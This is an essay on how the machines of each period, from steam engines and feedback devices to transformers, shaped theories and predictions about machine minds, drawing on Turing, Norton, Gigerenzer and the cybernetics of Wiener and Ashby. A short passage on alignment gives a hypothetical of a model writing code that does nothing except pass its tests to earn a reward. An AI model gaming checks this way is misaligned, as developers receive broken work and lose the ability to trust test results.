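# How the Technology of Each Era Shaped Predictions About Machine Minds

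## What makes a general claim about machine minds depend on the machines of its day?

Since the 1940s, engineers, philosophers and journalists have made general claims about machine minds, some about what such minds could never do and others about how dangerous they would be. They had no finished machine mind to examine, so they reasoned from the machines of their own time. A general claim about machine minds is technology-dependent when people support it with a feature of the machines of the day.

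An early example is the belief that a machine is only good for one job. In a paper on whether machines can think, the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) explained that a person sees thousands of machines over a lifetime, each with a very limited purpose, and "when required for a minutely different purpose they are useless". The person naturally concludes that all machines must be like this. The observation was right for looms and lawnmowers, but by 1950 there were digital computers, which can change jobs when somebody changes the program. Turing attributed many of the old limits to a lack of storage, since machines that could hold even a thousand digits had been very rare until shortly before he wrote. He also recalled that a few years earlier, people often refused to believe what a digital computer could do if they were not told how it worked.

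### The pattern and its missing premise

The reasoning in Turing's example has three steps:

1. Present machines have feature F.
2. Feature F produces property P.
3. Therefore, machine minds will have property P.

Here F is a small store and P is a small range of behaviour. Step 3 does not follow from steps 1 and 2, because neither of them concerns machines that nobody has built yet. Adding the premise that future machines will also have F makes the argument valid. People tend to leave this premise out, and it is often the one they have the least evidence for.

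Rejecting the missing premise removes this argument for the conclusion, but it doesn't show that the conclusion is false. Future machines with enormous storage could still behave narrowly for some other reason. A modern computer that runs only a heating program, for example, has plenty of storage but does one thing all day.

It might seem that the real mistake is going from some machines to all machines. But people go from "some" to "all" constantly, and often they are right to. The philosopher of science John Norton (2003), in *A Material Theory of Induction*, compares two inferences with exactly the same form. Some samples of bismuth melt at 271°C, so all samples of bismuth do. Some samples of wax melt at 91°C, so all samples of wax do. The inference about bismuth is so safe that chemistry textbooks rely on it, and the inference about wax is poor. Bismuth is an element, and samples of an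 element are generally alike in whatever fixes their melting point. "Wax" is a name for various mixtures of hydrocarbons. So what licenses the generalization, on Norton's account, is a fact about the subject matter, and the form of the argument can't supply it. (Even the fact about elements has exceptions, since sulphur comes in several forms with different melting points.)

"Machine" looks much more like "wax" than like "bismuth". The word covers looms, thermostats, chess programs and neural networks, which have little in common except that people made them. Seeing more of them doesn't help much. Norton's later book, *The Material Theory of Induction*, describes how Marie Curie processed tons of uranium ore to get a few tenths of a gram of radium. From that small sample, she and Ernest Rutherford confidently described the crystals of radium salts in general, because chemists already knew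 a good deal about how crystals behave. Turing's observer has seen thousands of machines but has no comparable knowledge to justify generalizing from them.

The choice of which property to generalize also matters. Common salt usually forms cubes, but Norton points out that it can form octahedra if urea is present. A chemist would therefore be wrong to infer that all salt crystals are perfect cubes, but right to infer that they all belong to the cubic system, a family defined by three equal axes at right angles. Someone who generalizes about machines can make the same mistake by picking a property that doesn't carry over to other machines but is similar to one that does.

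### False claims, overstated claims and general claims

Some claims about machines were already false of existing machines, so no one needed a better computer to see the mistake. Turing considered the idea that a machine can never take anyone by surprise, and replied that machines frequently surprised him, largely because he predicted their behaviour with hurried and careless calculations. He traced the idea to the mistaken assumption that once a mind has a fact, it immediately has all the consequences of that fact too.

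Other claims were true, or at least reasonable, until somebody made them more general. In 1842 Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer designed by Charles Babbage, had "no pretensions to originate anything" and could do whatever people knew how to order it to do. She was describing one design. According to Turing, the physicist Douglas Hartree commented in 1949 that her remark didn't rule out electronic equipment that could learn, though the machines built or planned in her time didn't seem to have this ability. Turing agreed, and added that the Engine was a universal computer, so with enough storage and speed it could have imitated any later digital machine that could learn. Lovelace's evidence doesn't support the much broader claim that a machine can never do anything really new.

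A technology can also suggest a claim that holds well beyond it. The best example comes from steam power. In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot, in *Reflections on the Motive Power of Fire*, asked whether there is a limit to the work an engine can get from heat. Steam engines prompted the question, but he wanted principles that would apply "not only to steam-engines but to all imaginable heat-engines". So he set aside pistons and boilers and considered only a hot body, a cold body and some substance that carries heat from one to the other.

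Carnot argued that no engine can get more work out of the same heat than an ideal, reversible one. An ideal engine produces work as heat passes from a hot body to a cold one. When run backwards, it uses the same amount of work to carry the heat back. If a better engine existed, part of its work could drive the ideal engine in reverse and return all the heat to the hot body. Some work would be left over, and the process could be repeated forever. That would be perpetual motion, which Carnot took to be impossible.

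As Norton (2022) explains in *How Analogy Helped Create the New Science of Thermodynamics*, the limit therefore depends only on the two temperatures. It is the same for steam, alcohol vapour or mercury. In modern notation, the largest share of heat that any engine can turn into work is 1 − T_cold/T_hot, with both temperatures measured from absolute zero. Carnot relied on a theory that treated heat as a fluid that nothing can create or destroy. Physicists later gave up that theory and had to repair his argument, but the limit stayed the same.

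### Why the origin of a claim does not refute it

The three-step pattern could easily be misused to dismiss people's claims because of the technology they grew up with, a mistake logicians call the genetic fallacy. Carnot thought as he did only because he grew up with steam engines, but that had no bearing on whether he was right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery* describes a similar distinction in the philosophy of science between the context of discovery (how somebody came to an idea) and the context of justification (what supports it).

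A belief's origin can sometimes be relevant to whether it is true, however. The philosopher Kevin Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, points out that if a belief comes from a reliable process, such as looking at a nearby object in daylight, its origin is good evidence that it is true. It is harder to show from its origin alone that a belief is probably false. That would require a process that gives wrong answers more often than right ones, and he thinks such processes are rare. Most unreliable processes are haphazard, so they are sometimes right. Klement's example is the magic eight-ball, a toy that gives random answers to yes-or-no questions and is right about half the time.

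Knowing where a claim about machine minds came from therefore helps identify which assumptions to check. If the claim's only support was a feature of earlier machines, and new machines lack that feature, the claim needs a new argument. One may exist, and a reasoner can begin to check by changing the assumption about the technology and seeing whether the conclusion still follows. Tools can also influence claims less directly, by giving people their idea of what a mind is.

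### The machines people had

The features that could play the part of F have changed a great deal since the 1940s, because the machines have.

| Technology | Main period | Where the behaviour comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback devices | 1940s and 1950s | A target and a way of correcting errors |
| Symbolic programs | Mid-1950s to 1980s | Hand-written rules for manipulating symbols, plus search |
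| Expert systems | 1970s and 1980s | Hundreds of rules gathered from specialists |
| Deep networks | 2012 onwards, with much older roots | Numerical weights adjusted on data |
| Transformer language models | 2017 onwards | Weights adjusted to predict text, then trained further |

These periods overlap. IEEE Spectrum's *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence* describes two rival camps that formed in the 1950s, one working on symbols and the other on neural networks, each convinced it was on the path to general intelligence. Approaches also fell out of favor and returned. Neural networks had vanished from AI textbooks by the 1980s, according to Communications of the ACM's *Between the Booms*, but by the mid-1990s students were meeting them as something new and exciting.

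A **feedback device** acts on the difference between how things are and how they should be. A thermostat measures a room's temperature, subtracts it from the target, and switches the heater on if the room is too cold. As the room warms, the measurement changes, and eventually the thermostat switches the heater off. It needs no description of the house or the weather because it keeps correcting the error. Feedback was the central idea of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, which took shape in the 1940s. In 1943, Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts published the first mathematical model of a network of neurons.

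A **symbolic program** works on explicit statements. The programmer writes facts in a formal language, along with rules for turning one statement into another, and the program searches for a series of steps from the facts to the goal. The approach took off around a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College that gave artificial intelligence its name. One early program, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's Logic Theorist, proved 38 of the 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, a work on the foundations of mathematics (Toosi, Bottino and colleagues, *A brief history of AI*, 2021). The search can get very large. With 10 possible moves at each step, there are a million ways to take six steps, so programmers add rules of thumb for which moves to try first.

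An **expert system** is a symbolic program that relies more on knowledge of one narrow subject than on general search. Its builders interview specialists and turn what they learn into if-then rules. A medical rule might link a few laboratory findings to a likely type of bacterium. The program takes the facts of a case, finds the rules that fit, adds their conclusions to the facts, and repeats until it reaches a diagnosis. MYCIN, developed at Stanford in the mid-1970s, used about 600 rules to identify blood infections and recommend doses of antibiotics. Toosi and colleagues write that it performed on par with human experts. Because people wrote the rules, they could also read them, and the system contained only knowledge that someone had written down.

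A **deep network** has no such list of rules. It consists of layers of simple units, loosely modelled on brain cells. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function:

output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

During training, an algorithm compares the network's final output with the right answer, calculates how much each weight contributed to the error, and changes every weight slightly to reduce it. It repeats this over a large set of examples. In a network for images, the first layers might learn to detect edges and deeper layers to combine edges into faces, even though no programmer described an edge or a face.

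Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron of the late 1950s learned by adjusting weights, but it had only one layer of them, and a single layer can't represent the rule "one or the other, but not both". In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams demonstrated backpropagation, a method for working out the adjustments across many layers. Enough computing power and data came later. In 2012 a network called AlexNet won a contest in sorting images into 1,000 categories, with an error rate of 15 percent against 26 percent for the runner-up, according to IEEE Spectrum.

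A **transformer language model** is a deep network that takes in text as a series of small pieces, usually words or parts of words, and converts them into lists of numbers. Its distinctive part is a mechanism called attention, which calculates how relevant the other available pieces are to each piece and mixes in more information from the more relevant ones. In "the dog chased the ball until it rolled under the shed", attention lets the model draw heavily on the numbers for "ball" when it updates those for "it". After many layers, the model gives a probability to every possible next piece. A program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A model can also write intermediate text, which researchers call its chain of thought, before answering.

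"Transformer" is the name of an architecture, meaning the layout of the computation. What a model learns to do with this layout depends on its training. In pretraining, the first and broadest stage, the model is trained to predict large amounts of mostly human-made data. The usual penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the piece of data that came next. A probability of 50 percent gives a penalty of about 0.7, and a probability of 1 percent gives about 4.6. To keep the penalty low, the model has to learn whatever helps with prediction, including grammar, facts and the ways people tend to write.

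Reinforcement learning usually comes later and works differently. The model tries something, a scoring procedure gives it a reward, and the training algorithm makes highly rewarded behaviour more likely. The score might come from people who compare two answers or from a program that checks whether code runs. The idea is much older than language models. Arthur Samuel's checkers program of 1956, which Toosi and colleagues count as the first to use it, learned to beat Samuel. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that since January 2025, improvements have come increasingly from such later training and from extra computation when the model is used, whereas earlier gains came mostly from bigger models and more pretraining. "Language models do P" can therefore be a claim about the architecture, the human-made data or the rewards, and each of these could change while the others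 stay the same.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, or what is good for people. These goals can conflict, since a user may intend something harmful. A reward meant to capture an intention can also fail to match it. For example, a developer who wants working software might reward a model whenever its code passes a set of tests. Working code will earn the reward, but so will code that does nothing except pass those tests.

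## How do a period's tools become its theories of mind?

Between about 1940 and 1955, American experimental psychologists adopted a new set of statistical methods for drawing conclusions from their data. Soon afterwards, some of them began to describe the mind itself as a statistician. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer (1991), in *From Tools to Theories*, argues that the second development came out of the first. He calls the process the tools-to-theories heuristic (a heuristic is a rule of thumb, here one for coming up with ideas), and it has two parts:

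1. Scientists who use a tool routinely start to borrow from it when they theorize about their subject.
2. Other scientists are more likely to accept the new theory if they use the tool too.

Someone who expects future machines to share a feature of present ones already has an idea of what a mind is. Gigerenzer asks where that idea comes from. He argues that a group of theories about perception and thinking, all from the three or four decades before he wrote, started with tools. A tool here is anything researchers use to test theories, such as a clock or a statistical test. He doesn't claim that every theory starts this way.

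### Two statistical methods that became theories

One of his two main cases is how people detect a faint tone. Since the 19th century, psychologists had held that a person hears the tone if its effect on the nervous system exceeds a fixed threshold. In 1954 Wilson Tanner and John Swets proposed that the listener instead decides whether a tone is present, in the way a statistician would.

The statisticians they had in mind were Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, who devised a procedure for choosing between two hypotheses. The user calculates how probable the data would be under each hypothesis, divides one probability by the other, and compares the ratio with a cut-off. The user can accept the new hypothesis when it is false (a Type I error) or reject it when it is true (a Type II error). Moving the cut-off makes one error rarer and the other more common, so where to put it depends on which error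 would be worse.

In signal detection theory, the brain receives a noisy sensory reading x and calculates the same kind of ratio:

L(x) = p(x | tone and noise) / p(x | noise alone)

The listener says "yes" if L(x) is above the cut-off. A Type I error is now a false alarm, and a Type II error is a miss.

Suppose the readings form two bell curves of equal width, one for noise alone and one for tone and noise, with their centres two standard deviations apart. That distance measures how good the listener's hearing is. A listener who puts the cut-off halfway between the centres will detect 84 percent of the tones and give false alarms on 16 percent of the silent trials. Another listener with equally good hearing might say "yes" to any reading above the centre of the noise curve. This listener will detect 98 percent of the tones, but with false alarms on 50 percent of the silent trials. An experimenter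 who counted only detected tones would wrongly conclude that the second person hears better. (The second strategy makes sense if misses are about seven times as bad as false alarms and half of the trials have a tone.)

To test the theory, experimenters had to record both kinds of error. As far as Gigerenzer can tell, this wasn't common before psychologists adopted the new statistics. Tanner and Swets admitted that their theory seemed "inconsistent with the large quantity of existing data", and they criticized the form of that data. So the theory can't have come from summarizing earlier findings. It fairly clearly came from statistics, since Tanner later called his model a "Neyman-Pearson" detector and drew flowcharts with a little statistician inside the brain.

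Gigerenzer's other main case is Harold Kelley's attribution theory of 1967, which is about how people decide what caused something. Kelley modelled it on analysis of variance, a method developed by the statistician Ronald Fisher. An experimenter who compares several groups calculates

F = variation between the groups / variation within the groups

and a large F suggests that whatever differs between the groups has an effect. Kelley proposed that ordinary people do something similar without realizing it. Suppose a dog barks at a visitor. If other dogs bark at this visitor too, and this dog rarely barks at anyone else, the visitor is probably the cause. If no other dog barks and this one barks at everybody, the cause is probably the dog.

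By the time Kelley proposed this, about 70 percent of experimental articles in psychology used analysis of variance. His theory had more than 900 references within a decade. It also changed what researchers showed participants. The Belgian psychologist Albert Michotte had earlier used moving dots, and his participants directly saw one dot push another. Analysis of variance needs repeated observations, so researchers after Kelley told participants how often things happened. Jean Piaget had distinguished 17 kinds of causality in children's thinking, but Kelley's theory concentrated on the one kind that psychologists used analysis of variance to find.

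Kelley's theory also reflected habits that were not part of the mathematics. In the early 19th century, astronomers used similar tests to reject suspicious observations, because they trusted the theory more than the data. Psychologists instead used the tests to reject hypotheses. Gigerenzer suggests that if Kelley had lived among those astronomers, he would have described a mind that starts from its expectations and checks the data against them.

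### Theories that came too early

If familiarity with a tool helps theories based on it gain acceptance, similar theories should have failed before psychologists knew the tool. Experimental psychologists had little interest in inferential statistics before 1940, but by 1955 more than 80 percent of experimental articles in leading journals used them. Gigerenzer looks for people who had the relevant idea before this change and finds two main examples.

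In the early 1940s Egon Brunswik, a psychologist at Berkeley, described perception as the work of an "intuitive statistician" who calculates correlations between cues and objects. His colleagues mostly rejected the idea. Correlation was the favourite method of a rival group, psychologists who studied differences between people, and one critic called it "an instrument of the devil". In 1927 L. L. Thurstone had proposed a model of perceptual judgement that was mathematically equivalent to signal detection theory, with the same two overlapping bell curves, but neither he nor his followers thought of adding a decision-maker who weighs the consequences of two kinds of error.

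Two cases are not many, and Brunswik's is hard to interpret because he was early, used an unpopular method and took years to explain the analogy clearly. Thurstone's is better evidence, since he had the mathematics and still didn't think of the mind as a statistician. *Rediscovering the Past* (1994) points out that Gustav Fechner had already applied the bell curve to human discrimination when he founded experimental psychology in the 19th century. The new tool added response bias, meaning a person's tendency to say "yes" or "no".

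The explanation of acceptance has a problem, however. According to Replication Index's *The Mythical Marriage of Fisher and Neyman-Pearson* (2025), psychologists seldom calculated the rate of Type II errors, even after a well-known call to do so in 1962. If so, the people who accepted signal detection theory had little practice with the feature it took from Neyman and Pearson. Gigerenzer and the philosopher Thomas Sturm (2011), in *¿Herramientas=teorías=datos?*, hold that practical familiarity with a tool is enough, without deep understanding. That is plausible, but it makes the claim harder to test, because almost any community that has heard of a method could then count as familiar with it. Psychologists could also have taken the theory from engineers, who had applied the same mathematics to radar receivers, rather than from their own data analysis.

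### The computer, and Simon's reply

In *Mind as Computer* (1996), Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein extended the argument from statistics to computers. Their main example was Herbert Simon, co-author of the Logic Theorist. Simon learned to program an IBM 701 in the summer of 1954, and later that summer he began to think of both people and computers as systems that manipulate symbols. Some features of the machine then appeared in his theories. Computers of the time did one thing at a time, so he found it natural to suppose that people do too. One result was EPAM, a program that simulated memorizing, in which the amount learned was roughly proportional to the time spent.

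Most psychologists were slow to accept the idea of the mind as a computer. Harvard's Center for Cognitive Studies had a computer, and George Miller, one of its co-founders, was enthusiastic about the new approach, but by 1969 the centre had not used the machine to simulate thinking. In 1965–66 the computer ran for an average of 83 hours a week, 56 of which went on debugging and maintenance. In *Herbert Simon on mind as computer*, a later chapter built around Simon's letters, Gigerenzer and Goldstein write that psychologists accepted the idea only when personal computers reached their laboratories in the late 1970s. Simon found this explanation convincing.

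The dates don't fit this explanation very well, though. Simon himself estimated that the number of researchers in the field doubled or tripled between about 1973 and 1979, but the Apple II only went on sale in 1977. Larger shared computers explain that growth better. Gigerenzer and Sturm report that 15 percent of the US National Institute of Mental Health's cognitive research grants included money for computing in 1967, and 46 percent did in 1975. But the theory's popularity could have caused part of that rise, since anyone who wants to simulate thinking has to budget for a computer.

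Simon agreed that the computer had been crucial, but he objected to the word "metaphor". He regarded a program that simulates human thought as a psychological theory, with the same standing as the differential equations of physics. He had a point, because a program has to specify every step, whereas a metaphor like "Achilles is a lion" doesn't specify what Achilles will do next. Researchers can compare the program's steps with what people report when they think aloud while solving the same problem. Simon's view is compatible with Gigerenzer and Goldstein's history, because a theory can begin as a comparison and later become precise enough to test.

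It can still be hard to tell which features of a program are meant as claims about the mind. Gigerenzer and Sturm give the example of Willem Levelt's 1989 model of speaking, whose components have no access to one another's inner workings. Programmers write subroutines this way because isolated pieces are easier for people to read and correct, but the computer runs just as well without the isolation. Levelt's model therefore included a rule of good programming style as if it were a fact about speech, and critics attacked the model on this point.

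Simon also objected that the account was "a bit too one-sided". Plenty of engineers and mathematicians had used computers without seeing them as models of thought. He argued that he and his collaborator Allen Newell saw them that way because they had already been asking how people process information when they make decisions. John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky, two other founders of AI, independently had the idea of using computers to model symbolic processes, but they began with formal logic, while Newell and Simon used rules of thumb to guide a search. So the same tool led to different theories, depending on what people already wanted to explain.

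### Clocks and switchboards

The computer is often presented as the latest in a long line of such comparisons. *Not Cheating on the Turing Test* (2022), which cites the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, gives a typical version in which people compared the mind to a water clock in ancient Greece, to clockwork from the 14th to the 19th century, and to a steam engine in the industrial revolution. Such a short history leaves out a lot. *Language processing in humans and computers* (2024) recounts, for example, that René Descartes thought living bodies were essentially like the machines of his day but couldn't work out how such a body gives rise to a mind.

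In *Ninety Years of Mental Metaphors* (1983), Dedre Gentner and Jonathan Grudin examined 68 articles from *Psychological Review*, sampled once a decade from 1894 to 1975, and found 265 metaphors for the mind. Early authors often compared ideas to living creatures, describing them, for example, as struggling with one another. Comparisons with mathematical, physical or artificial systems rose from 5 in 1894–1915 to become the largest group by 1955–1975. Gentner and Grudin suggest that psychologists wanted metaphors that would generate predictions. A formula or a program has parts that constrain one another, so one assumption leads to several testable consequences, whereas little follows from comparing memory to a swimming fish.

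Their survey supports the general idea that psychologists increasingly borrowed from technology and mathematics. It gives less support to Gigerenzer's narrower thesis about the tools scientists use in their own research. One metaphor from 1925–1945 compares the nervous system to a telephone switchboard, which psychologists didn't use to test their theories. General familiarity with a machine seems enough to suggest a comparison, even if daily use helps turn the comparison into a detailed theory.

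### What would count against the account

If people regularly modelled theories on tools they had not yet used, that would count against the discovery part. The acceptance part would be weakened if communities readily accepted such theories without using the tool, which has happened at least once. In the 1960s, the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that mental states are related to the brain roughly as software is to hardware. His papers soon greatly influenced philosophers, although they had no new need for laboratory computers. Gigerenzer and Sturm mention this case to show that psychologists remained reluctant even when the idea was available and successful elsewhere. But it also suggests that daily use of a tool matters more in some fields than in others.

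A tool can also be common for decades without becoming a theory. Gigerenzer and Sturm list as examples the simple weights that Fechner used, the chronoscope that measured reaction times, and brain scanners. These examples are consistent with their claim that tools *can* inspire theories. But because some tools never do, nobody can use the heuristic to predict which tool will be next.

The philosopher David Papineau, whom Gigerenzer and Sturm quote, asked how psychologists could be tracking the truth if they believed a theory because of changes in their training and equipment. He answered that acceptance might require both familiarity and good experimental support. Gigerenzer and Sturm think this is too simple, since some of the supporting data existed only because researchers had already assumed the theory. They agree, though, that a theory's origin in a tool doesn't make it wrong.

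Signal detection theory is the best example of a tool-inspired theory that lasted. Michael Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* describes it as the primary model of performance in sensory experiments, because it lets experimenters estimate a person's sensitivity and bias separately. A statistical method might describe hearing well because the statistician and the listener both have to choose between two possibilities on noisy evidence. The mathematics applies to anything that faces this problem, whatever it is made of.

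Machines sometimes resemble minds because people modeled them on a mind or a group of people. During the French Revolution, the engineer Gaspard de Prony needed enormous mathematical tables. He had a few excellent mathematicians choose the formulas, seven or eight trained people prepare the work, and 70 or 80 unskilled workers do millions of additions and subtractions. Charles Babbage then designed machinery to replace the workers, as Gigerenzer and Goldstein recount. *The brain is a computer is a brain* (2021) notes that the word "computer" originally meant a person who does calculations. Before Simon and Newell had the Logic Theorist running on a machine, they tried it out by having Simon's wife, his children and some graduate students each play one part of the program.

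The 1943 paper by Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts is another case where ideas about minds influenced machines. They treated a neuron as a unit that either fires or doesn't, depending on its inputs, and showed that networks of such units can carry out logical operations. In 1945 John von Neumann used these idealized neurons to describe the logical design of the EDVAC, an early computer meant to keep its program in memory. Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron also built on this work. McCulloch and Pitts had borrowed from formal logic and referred to Turing's theoretical computing machines, so the influence went both ways. But when people later remarked that brains resemble computers, they were partly rediscovering an idea about brains that had gone into the computer's design.

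### The problem of circularity

Gigerenzer and Sturm worry most about what happens after a community accepts a tool-inspired theory. Researchers take a theory from their favourite tool, use the theory to decide what data they need, and then collect and analyse the data with the same tool. The tool, the theory and the data may then seem to support one another without any independent check. For example, if experimenters give people tables of frequencies and ask for causes, the answers may fit Kelley's theory reasonably well, but they can't show whether people normally think about causes in terms of frequencies.

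Assumptions about the right way to use a tool can have a similar effect. In a famous problem by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, 85 percent of a city's cabs are Green and 15 percent are Blue. A witness who is right 80 percent of the time says that the cab in an accident was Blue. Bayes's rule gives the probability that it really was:

(0.15 × 0.80) / (0.15 × 0.80 + 0.85 × 0.20) = 0.12 / 0.29 ≈ 0.41

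Participants' median answer was 0.80, and Kahneman and Tversky concluded that people neglect the proportions of cabs. Gigerenzer replies that statisticians disagree about such problems. Anyone who considers the two colours equally likely before hearing the witness will get 0.80, and the Neyman-Pearson approach gives answers from 0.28 to 0.82, depending on the assumptions made about the witness. It is debatable whether a reasonable person would ignore the proportions when the problem states them. Still, psychologists set out to explain the gap between 0.80 and 0.41 as an "error", and the size of that error depends on which statistical answer they treat as correct.

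Researchers can look for circularity by asking a question in a different form. When people say they are 100 percent certain of their answers to general knowledge questions, they are right only about 80 percent of the time, a gap psychologists call overconfidence. Gigerenzer and two colleagues asked participants for the usual confidence ratings and, after each batch of questions, for an estimate of how many they had got right. On this second measure, the overestimation disappeared in 80 to 90 percent of participants. A general tendency to overrate one's knowledge does not easily explain this result. Gigerenzer and Sturm know of no general procedure for avoiding circularity, and recommend studying past cases and staying aware of where theories came from.

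### How far this extends to forecasts about AI

Gigerenzer's evidence is about psychologists who wanted to explain human minds, so it doesn't directly show anything about predictions of what machines will do. A psychologist who compares the mind to a computer is using one kind of thing to understand another, but for a forecaster, today's computers are early examples of the machines being predicted. A forecaster who expects future programs to resemble present ones may be generalizing from too few examples rather than using a metaphor.

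The thesis also applies to some fields outside psychology. In *How to Explain Behavior?*, Gigerenzer (2020) mentions electrophysiology, where scientists who studied nerves with electric currents began to speak of "nerve current". He also mentions finance, which is closer to forecasting. On an account he calls more controversial, methods for optimizing several quantities at once shaped the theory of how to choose investments. Many theorists then began to treat markets as if all possible outcomes and their probabilities were known. If this is right, a tool can influence what people expect from the future as well as how they describe the present.

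People could similarly take their idea of a machine mind from the AI programs they use most, though this is an extrapolation that none of Gigerenzer's cases tests. The circularity problem could be worse for forecasters, because they can't run experiments on a machine that doesn't exist yet, whereas psychologists can always go back to the people their theories are about. Researchers who base their idea of intelligence on their current programs will tend to choose tests that suit those programs, and high scores will then seem to confirm that idea.

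## What did cybernetics lead people to expect?

In the 1940s, the machines that behaved most like minds were those that corrected their own errors. The founders of cybernetics had worked with such machines and drew general conclusions from them about purpose, control and intelligence. By the end of the 1950s, they could also base such conclusions on learning programs and artificial neurons.

### Purpose as feedback

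During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow worked on a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived. The project was not a success, as Andrew Pickering writes in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, but it led Wiener to think about purpose in terms of feedback. He and Bigelow then wrote a short paper with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth.

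Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, considered only what an object does, not what is inside it. They called behaviour purposeful if an observer can interpret it as directed at a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object stands in a definite relation to something else. A torpedo that steers towards its target is purposeful in this sense. A clock is not, although somebody made it for a purpose, because its movement has no final condition. A gun isn't either, since anyone can fire it at random.

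A device that aims a gun shows how feedback can steer behaviour towards a goal:

1. The device measures the error, which is the angle between the gun and the target.
2. A motor turns the gun towards the target by k times that angle.
3. The device measures the error again and repeats.

Each round multiplies the error by (1 − k). Suppose the gun starts 10 degrees off. If k is 0.5, the error falls to 5 degrees, then 2.5, then 1.25. This is negative feedback, because each correction works against the error. If k is 2.5, the gun swings 15 degrees past the target, then 22.5 degrees past it in the other direction, and the swings keep getting wider.

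Rosenblueth and his colleagues described the same fault in a machine that chases a light. They noticed that people with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain at the back of the head, move in a very similar way when they lift a glass of water. The hand swings more and more widely until the water spills. They suggested, based on this similarity to a faulty machine, that the cerebellum's main function is to control feedback in voluntary movement.

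A gun also has to aim ahead of a moving target. If a plane flies at 100 metres a second and the shell takes 10 seconds to arrive, the gun must point a kilometre ahead of the plane. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" ranked this kind of prediction by order. A cat that runs to where a mouse will be makes a first-order prediction. Throwing a stone at a moving target takes a second-order prediction, because the thrower must foresee the paths of both the stone and the target. The paper suggested that people might differ from other mammals partly in being able to make higher-order predictions.

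The broadest claim Rosenblueth and his colleagues made was that "all purposeful behavior may be considered to require negative feed-back". This is true of a homing torpedo but less obviously true of a snake's strike, which is too fast to correct on the way. To include the strike, they had to count as feedback the signals that reach the snake before it moves. The claim is even harder to apply to someone who searches the house for a coin that is in the car. The search has a purpose, but no signal comes from the coin. The person must have some internal description of the goal, and Rosenblueth and his colleagues had left internal structure out of their account.

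The idea that a machine can have a goal without being alive or conscious does not depend on torpedoes, since the definition does not refer to what the object is made of. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" also limited its claim about ability, saying only that a robot built with the parts available in 1943 would have "quite rudimentary" learning and memory. Others were bolder. Warren McCulloch, who had helped to found the field, recalled that Wiener and his friends had shown how feedback applied to all goal-directed activity "from steam engines to human societies". He also admitted that the group had been very ambitious and was guilty of "gross ignorance".

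### Ashby's law and the intelligence amplifier

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby wanted to know how well any regulator could work. In 1947 he built the homeostat, which Asaro's *An historical essay on cybernetics* describes as four connected units that searched for a pattern of electrical currents able to resist disturbances. His textbook *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) set out a limit on regulation that he called the law of requisite variety.

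Imagine a regulator that faces nine possible disturbances and has three possible responses. The disturbance and the response together determine the outcome. Ashby assumed that if the response stays the same, different disturbances always lead to different outcomes. Any one outcome can then occur only once for each response, so it can cover at most three of the nine disturbances. The regulator therefore can't get the number of outcomes below 9/3 = 3, however cleverly it chooses. To produce the same outcome every time, it would need nine responses. In general:

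number of outcomes ≥ number of disturbances / number of responses

Ashby usually measured variety in bits. Each bit doubles the number of possibilities, so dividing the number of disturbances by the number of responses becomes a subtraction. Eight disturbances (3 bits) and two responses (1 bit) leave at least four outcomes (2 bits). The Cybernetics Society quotes his slogan for this, "only variety can destroy variety".

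Ashby pointed out that no new device or electronic circuit could overthrow the law, because the law is about the possible arrangements of a table. It therefore depends even less on technology than Carnot's limit on engines, which relies on facts about heat. But the law applies only where its assumption holds. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives the example of a bacterium that copes with a complex environment even though it can only increase or decrease its random movements. Many disturbances never do any harm, just as thick walls keep out much of the cold before the heating has to respond. Ashby added a term to allow for this, but people often quote the law without it.

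Ashby also applied the law where nobody had counted anything. He wrote that Hitler's power to regulate Germany was "just 1 man-power, and no more", although people said Hitler had total control over the country. Ashby added that the future would have to test this claim.

Devices that work by correcting errors have a further limit. The thermostat in a water bath can't detect that somebody is about to put a cold flask in the water. It can respond only once the temperature starts to fall. If it kept the temperature perfectly constant, it would have no signal to guide its corrections, so a regulator of this kind always has to allow small errors to prevent large ones.

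Ashby's most ambitious proposal was to amplify intelligence. He reasoned that a person can regulate far more by building a regulator than by doing the work directly. Suppose a water bath needs 100 corrections a day, each a choice between heating and cooling. That is 36,500 bits of choice in a year. If building a thermostat takes 1,000 bits of choice, the thermostat provides about 36 times that much in a year. The difference comes mostly from the surroundings, which supply the thermostat with the temperature at each moment.

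Ashby then argued that solving a problem is largely, perhaps entirely, a matter of selecting the right answer from a set of possible ones, so if machines can amplify selection, they can also amplify intelligence. Time's *Intelligence Amplifier* compared the idea to a bulldozer, whose engine amplifies the driver's muscles, and quoted his remark that any random sequence, if long enough, "will contain all the answers". One part of the machine would generate possible answers and another would pick out the good ones. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Intelligence Amplification* explains this with chess. A computer can't play better than its programmer if the programmer lists all the good moves for it, but it can if it examines more moves than the programmer could and remembers what worked.

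A long random sequence contains far more wrong answers than right ones, so the obvious difficulty is the time needed to search it. Ashby imagined looking for one particular atom among the roughly 10⁷³ in the visible universe. At a million atoms a second, the search would take so many centuries that the number would not fit across the page. But someone who could ask which half of the universe the atom was in, then which half of that half, and so on, would need only about 243 questions, or just over four minutes at one question a second.

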